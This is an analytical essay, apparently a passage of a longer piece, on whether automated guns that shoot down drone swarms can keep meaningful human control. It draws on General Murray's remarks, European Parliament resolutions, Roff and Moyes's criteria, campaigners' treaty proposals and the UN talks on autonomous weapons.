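Two West Point academics, Hitoshi Nasu and Colonel Christopher Korpela, made a legal version of the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, which responded to campaigners for a ban rather than to Murray. They wrote that a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and that those investing most in the technology are unlikely to join, which would leave law-abiding countries without weapons that could decide a future war. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi,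 warned in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) that his country had less than two years to master AI drone warfare, and predicted that human involvement would shrink by 2027.

The main weakness of this argument is that every country can use it. In Big Think's *Hyperwar*, Scharre used the same gunslinger image as Marks but was more pessimistic. He concluded that when shooting a split second earlier makes survival much more likely, militaries will probably automate, and wars could spiral out of human control. Each side would have given up control to keep pace with the others, and might not gain an advantage.

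The argument about unscrupulous rivals also matters less for drone defense than for autonomous weapons that attack people, where Murray wanted restraint whatever Russia or China did. In a duel, how fast one side must be depends on how fast the other is. But a drone defender's time depends on how far away the drones are and how fast they fly, and it would be the same if the enemy had checked that every launch was legal. The case for letting a gun shoot at drones with no one aboard therefore doesn't depend on rivals being unscrupulous.

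### Later officers and recent drone combat

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, raised a similar theme in August 2025. He wanted defenses that could identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor", saying, "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* took him to mean defenses that work without involving a human. His quoted words mention automating only the choice of interceptor, which is close to the choice of "effectors" that Murray had wondered about leaving to a machine.

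That December, Casey called more explicitly for weapons that engage drones autonomously with a human on the loop, built from the remote-controlled machine guns that many Army vehicles already carry. His article opens with an imagined battle in which a sergeant has an override button. The sergeant wonders whether the gun has found friendly drones, then sees from the map that they are in the wrong place to be friendly. The gun marks them as hostile and fires a moment later. The sergeant has time for only one check, though Casey meant the scene to show the system working.

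In May 2026 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, a civilian, told the House Armed Services Committee that against drone swarms "a human being cannot do that alone", according to IANS's *Drones will define future wars*. His wording leaves open whether software should help people decide or decide for them. General Christopher LaNeve told the same hearing that the Army was moving lessons from Ukraine into its training and doctrine. In the published reports, neither they nor Gainey mentioned Murray.

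Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy head of US Northern Command, said in August 2026 that the military was "ill-equipped" to stop a swarm over the United States because it lacked sensors and weapons. "Detection is obviously the biggest issue," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Top Northcom general adds to drumbeat of warnings about weak drone defenses*. Later detection also leaves people less time to decide. A swarm flying at 30 meters per second arrives in 33 seconds if it is first seen one kilometer away, compared with 100 seconds at three kilometers.

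In combat, coordinated swarms have so far been small. Ukrainian forces have used software from the company Swarmer that lets drones settle the timing and order of an attack among themselves. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* called it the first known routine use of swarming in combat and relayed the company's statement that humans approve the strikes. The software cut a crew from nine people to three, United24 Media reported, and Swarmer had tested it with up to 25 drones. In May 2026 Ukrainian officials still put full-scale use a few years away, according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*

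Drones have been launched in large numbers without that kind of coordination. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Russia launched more than 6,000 Shahed-type attack drones in July 2025, up from 423 a year earlier. That is nearly 200 a day, but they were spread across a country, which is a different problem from 100 drones closing on one unit.

The best combat evidence for Murray's doubt that humans can keep up is Carey's report that drone operators in Ukraine face more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Those operators are mostly attacking, often against targets with people in them, so their experience supports his point about speed, but in cases where he insisted on keeping a human involved. Patriot and Phalanx can engage missiles automatically, but a person can stay in charge of missile defense. A retired Patriot battalion commander who discussed Iran's barrages with The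 War Zone described a "human in the loop, the decision maker", who directs the units below.

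## The case for keeping meaningful human control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, apparently never responded to Murray by name. Its arguments against weapons that choose their own targets apply to much of what he said, but it was addressing diplomats in Geneva. In the press, The Defense Post and Asia Times both contrasted Murray with the European Parliament, which had voted on military AI five days before his January webinar.

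### The vote in the European Parliament

Both outlets made the vote sound more binding than it was. The Defense Post wrote that the EU had adopted "more stringent ethical guidelines", and Asia Times wrote that the Parliament had "ruled" that a human must always make the decision to take lethal action. Members passed a resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*. They urged EU governments and officials to act, but the resolution had no legal force over any army.

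The Parliament and Murray also disagreed less than it seemed. In the resolution, the Parliament wanted human operators to make every decision to select a target and take lethal action, and it wanted a ban, without exceptions, on weapons beyond any human control or oversight. Murray had asked about shots that kill nobody, and in April he too insisted on having a human involved when a person's life was at stake. The Parliament even listed defense against drone swarms among the benefits of military robotics, along with clearing mines and fighting fires. But it wanted a person to be able to correct, halt or disable military AI at any moment. A gun that shoots down drones might meet that requirement, but only if a soldier were watching.

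Some members had come even closer to Murray's position, drawing nearly the same line three years before he did. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2018), one of the texts members proposed before an earlier vote on autonomous weapons, did not classify weapons as lethal autonomous weapons if they defend forces against fast threats such as missiles. Its sponsors wanted human operators to decide whether to engage "human-inhabited aircraft".

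### What makes control meaningful

The harder disagreement is over what counts as control. Article 36, the British group that proposed the standard, asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" but at first left the details open. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and Heather Roff, then a research fellow at Oxford, supplied some of those details in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats at the UN talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

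Roff and Moyes started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Their second premise was that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. The decision then rests on the computer's output, because someone with no information of their own has no basis for refusing.

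They then listed what strengthens control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings;
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability for the people who start the process.

All of these come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes accepted that where to draw the line is a political choice. They also accepted that some systems work faster than people can. For those systems they wanted some means of timely intervention, which could come from "another system, process, or human", so the standard does not rule out defense at machine speed.

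A gunner who approves shots at 100 drones in 100 seconds would be in the loop but would still fail this test, because there is no time to learn anything about each target. An officer who makes a single decision about the whole swarm might pass it if they know what the gun will fire at and what else is in the air, and can stop the gun.

Much depends on the meaning of "attack", which in the law of war includes defensive fire. Roff and Moyes wanted a human at the tactical level to make a legal judgment for every attack. A general's authorization of automatic defense across a whole region would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they conceded that one attack can involve many targets, and that the law does not settle how close together the targets must be or how long an attack may last. A hundred drones converging on one position within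 a minute or two look like one attack, while leaving a gun on all night to shoot at whatever turns up looks like several.

Meaningful human control, at least as two of its leading advocates defined it, does not require a person to approve every shot. Murray's first question, whether anyone could make 100 engagement decisions, therefore challenges the standard less than some of the coverage implied. He had told the January webinar that human control against swarms was "not impossible, but harder", according to The Defense Post.

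### The treaty that campaigners wanted in 2021

The campaign had published its proposals for a treaty in November 2019, and Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, promoted them through 2021. The most detailed account is *Areas of Alignment*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and published in July 2021. Under the proposed treaty, countries would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and weapons that use sensor data to target people. They would also take on specific duties to keep people in control of all other autonomous weapons.

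In a briefing paper for that December's UN conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a treaty covering every system in which sensor processing, rather than a human, determines what to attack. It would have included weapons that fire only at drones or missiles, such as a C-RAM or Phalanx gun in automatic mode. But the treaty would have regulated most of these guns, not banned them, because their targets are not people.

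| Weapon | Treaty proposed by the campaign and Human Rights Watch | Murray in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires only at drones or missiles, with a supervisor who can stop it | Allowed, with duties to keep meaningful human control | Open to it |
| The same gun, when nobody can stop it | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Weapon that finds and attacks crewed tanks by itself | Regulated, and banned if it lacks meaningful human control | Ruled out unless a human takes part |
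| Weapon that finds and attacks people by heat, weight or sound | Banned | Ruled out unless a human takes part |

For tanks, Murray's limit was arguably stricter than the campaign's specific ban on targeting people. His limit depended on whether anyone would die, while the ban concerned sensor data that represents people, such as body heat, and not a tank's radar signature. The general duty would still have applied to tanks. However, the campaign would have banned a weapon that finds people by criteria a commander set in advance, which Murray's wording could allow.

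The general duty would also have covered more than weapons. Human Rights Watch applied it to the use of force because people and software now share targeting decisions. By that reasoning, it would have covered Firestorm, the Army program that recommends which gun should hit which target, even though a person approves the shot.

The campaigners wanted operators to understand how a weapon works and what is around it. They wanted weapons to behave predictably, pass on relevant information and allow a human to intervene, and they wanted limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. None of these duties was sufficient alone. The supervised gun could do well on most of them if it covered the airspace over one base for the few minutes of an attack, with a trained soldier at the switch. It would do worse traveling with a column through unfamiliar country, mainly because its operators would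 know less about what else was flying nearby.

Many governments endorsed the phrase "human control", but evidently not all of them accepted what campaigners meant by it. At a UN meeting in September 2020, at least 30 of the 46 countries that spoke used the phrase, and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful" control, according to Human Rights Watch. India was among the 16, but a year later it joined Russia and the United States in opposing a new treaty, Human Rights Watch reported.

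### Kallenborn: limit the swarm

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unconventional weapons whom the US Army had named one of its "Mad Scientists", did not mention Murray but shared his premise about human limits, applying it to the attacker's weapon. In *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (Defense One, July 2021), he wrote that with swarms of 1,000 to a million drones "no human could plausibly have meaningful control".

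Kallenborn was responding to Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza in May, which he called the first in combat. A small number of drones coordinated their searches and helped to direct mortars and missiles, but he saw no sign that they had decided by themselves whom to kill. He worried that larger swarms would need more autonomy, since a 2008 study had found that a single operator could handle only four drones without a significant loss of effectiveness. Image-recognition software is so fragile, he wrote, that changing one pixel can make it mistake a stealth bomber for a dog. Mistakes by a very large swarm could kill civilians or friendly soldiers, or escalate a conflict by accident.

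He doubted that the great powers would accept a broad ban on autonomous weapons, so he suggested narrower limits on the most dangerous kinds, particularly swarms designed to attack people. He thought the great powers might agree to restrict weapons that threatened them without helping them much.

Kallenborn also wanted armies to develop cheap defenses that recharge quickly and can "hit multiple targets at once". He wrote that almost no existing defense could do this, and cited a 2012 simulation in which four of eight drones hit a US destroyer. Such a defense would itself raise Murray's question. The two men's conclusions are compatible, because restrictions on swarms that hunt people would still allow fast weapons that shoot swarms down. But one defense Kallenborn mentioned, a swarm that fights other swarms, is harder to reconcile with those restrictions. No human could control a large enough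 defensive swarm either, and one that can chase drones might need little alteration to chase soldiers.

The Canadian arms-control blog Ceasefire.ca used Kallenborn's argument to support a wider ban than he proposed. Its article *Swarming military drones bring new urgency to push for killer robot ban* quoted the line about meaningful control and urged Canada to champion a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general, though it acknowledged that Kallenborn thought a broad prohibition might be unattainable.

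### When the target is not empty

Murray's exception for unmanned targets is safe only if the weapon can distinguish them from manned ones. According to Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a weapon that finds its own targets applies force whenever its sensors detect a set of conditions that its makers or users have fixed, called a target profile. An anti-drone gun therefore fires at anything of, say, a certain size, speed and height, which may sometimes include a light aircraft or a helicopter.

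In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three American and British aircrew. Murray cited Patriot's automatic mode in his April speech as a precedent for letting machines fire. Breaking Defense added in parentheses that batteries "on automated mode" had caused the three deaths, and Asia Times repeated this in an editor's note.

Neither outlet cited an inquiry, and the fact that Patriots killed friendly aircrew does not by itself show which safeguard would have saved them. If a battery fired automatically, the deaths support requiring human approval. But if a crew member approved a launch because the screen showed an enemy missile, human approval was already in place and did not prevent the deaths.

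A defender of Murray's position could reply that a short-range gun is easier to confine than a Patriot battery. An army can close the airspace around a base, keep its own aircraft out and switch the gun on only during an attack. This argument is stronger for a base than for a unit on the move, which may share the airspace with its own helicopters. These measures also don't protect people on the ground, who could be hit by the gun's falling rounds or by explosives from a drone shot down over a town.

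Murray acknowledged in April that automation would lead to errors, saying "There will be mistakes made absolutely" and comparing them to the mistakes of any war, according to Asia Times. The risk to friendly pilots and bystanders is a strong reason to control where and when an automated anti-drone gun is on, but a weaker reason to require approval for each shot, because a soldier with one second per drone is unlikely to spot a friendly helicopter.

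### From defense to attack

An army that trusts a machine to shoot at drones may be tempted to let it shoot at trucks, then tanks, and eventually people. Roff and Moyes worried that interpretations of the law could expand in a similar way. They argued that as weapons become able to strike scattered targets over longer periods, armies may stretch the word "attack" until one human decision covers a whole campaign. A commander could then know less and less about what the weapon would hit while everyone still claimed to be obeying the law. Roff and Moyes wanted a requirement for meaningful human control partly to prevent this.

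US policy offers some evidence that permission to use autonomous weapons is spreading. In 2023 the Pentagon widened its exemption for supervised defensive guns, though only for use against equipment. This expanded permission within the category Murray was asking about but did not, on paper, extend it to the one he ruled out.

Murray's distinction does not rule out attacks on an enemy's robotic vehicles, and campaigners can reasonably say that a general's speech is a poor safeguard and that a treaty would be a better one. The same argument supports a treaty that permits autonomous guns against drones but prohibits autonomous weapons against people, which is roughly what the campaign proposed.

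Armies could also adopt autonomous attack weapons without first adopting autonomous defenses. Ceasefire.ca relayed a claim from *Foreign Policy* magazine that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, can "allegedly autonomously track and kill human targets". A ban on automatic guns at bases would not have prevented its development.

### Approving a swarm without looking

Making a single decision about a whole swarm gives an officer more time than making 100 separate ones, but the officer may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Breaking Defense raised this problem in its report on Murray's speech, saying the Army's difficulty was getting soldiers to trust AI enough to use it, but not so much that they "mindlessly click 'okay'" every time. The European Parliament similarly warned of clear risks when people base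 decisions solely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations.

Automation bias is the most serious of these objections to Murray's position, because it also undermines the part he considered settled. An officer facing a swarm may see a cluster of symbols that software has already labeled hostile and unmanned. With no other information, the officer's approval is as meaningless as the button press that Roff and Moyes described. At Project Convergence, a person approved each computer-generated order to the artillery, whose targets are likely to include people. If those approvals were automatic in practice, Murray's requirement for a human in the decision would have provided little control there either.

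The remedy is to give the officer something to check the label against, such as a record of friendly flights, a camera image, or a report from a soldier who can see the sky. In a 2020 paper that Human Rights Watch cited, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the related point that a person can control an autonomous weapon remotely only if the communication link can carry raw sensor data. With raw data, an operator can look at what the software looked at as well as its conclusion. This takes time, and with drones three kilometers away there may be enough for one check but not for 100.

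The Army could use exercises to test whether these approvals amount to real control. It could include a crewed aircraft in some of the simulated swarms and count how often officers refuse to fire. An officer who approves firing on every swarm, including the ones with a crewed aircraft, is not exercising control.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2021, Human Rights Watch asked member countries to open negotiations at their December conference or take the matter elsewhere. It cited the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which supporters had negotiated outside the convention. They completed the cluster munitions treaty within 15 months. The December conference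 did not open negotiations.

Negotiating a treaty in another forum would have been faster, but the United States and Russia would probably have stayed out. Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty can influence countries that never join, and noted that the United States had carried out only one cluster-munition strike since the 2008 ban. That example became weaker in 2023, when the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

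Human Rights Watch was still making the same demand in April 2026, when the progressive news site Common Dreams asked it how to rein in reckless AI development. By then Anthropic had lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. Coyle, the Human Rights Watch representative, called on governments to support "an international legally binding instrument" and to regulate military uses of AI.

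The convention's expert group has since worked to formulate elements of an instrument, under a mandate that leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding. The convention's members scheduled their Seventh Review Conference for November 2026 in Geneva.

Any rules from these talks would need to make clear whether they cover a gun that shoots only at drones. Sari (2026), a working paper from the University of Exeter, quotes a definition that the chair of the UN expert group had recently used. Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can find, choose and attack a target without its operator taking part. The target does not have to be a person. If the negotiators keep this definition, the rules could apply to the gun Murray had in mind, and they would then have to settle how much control its operator needs.
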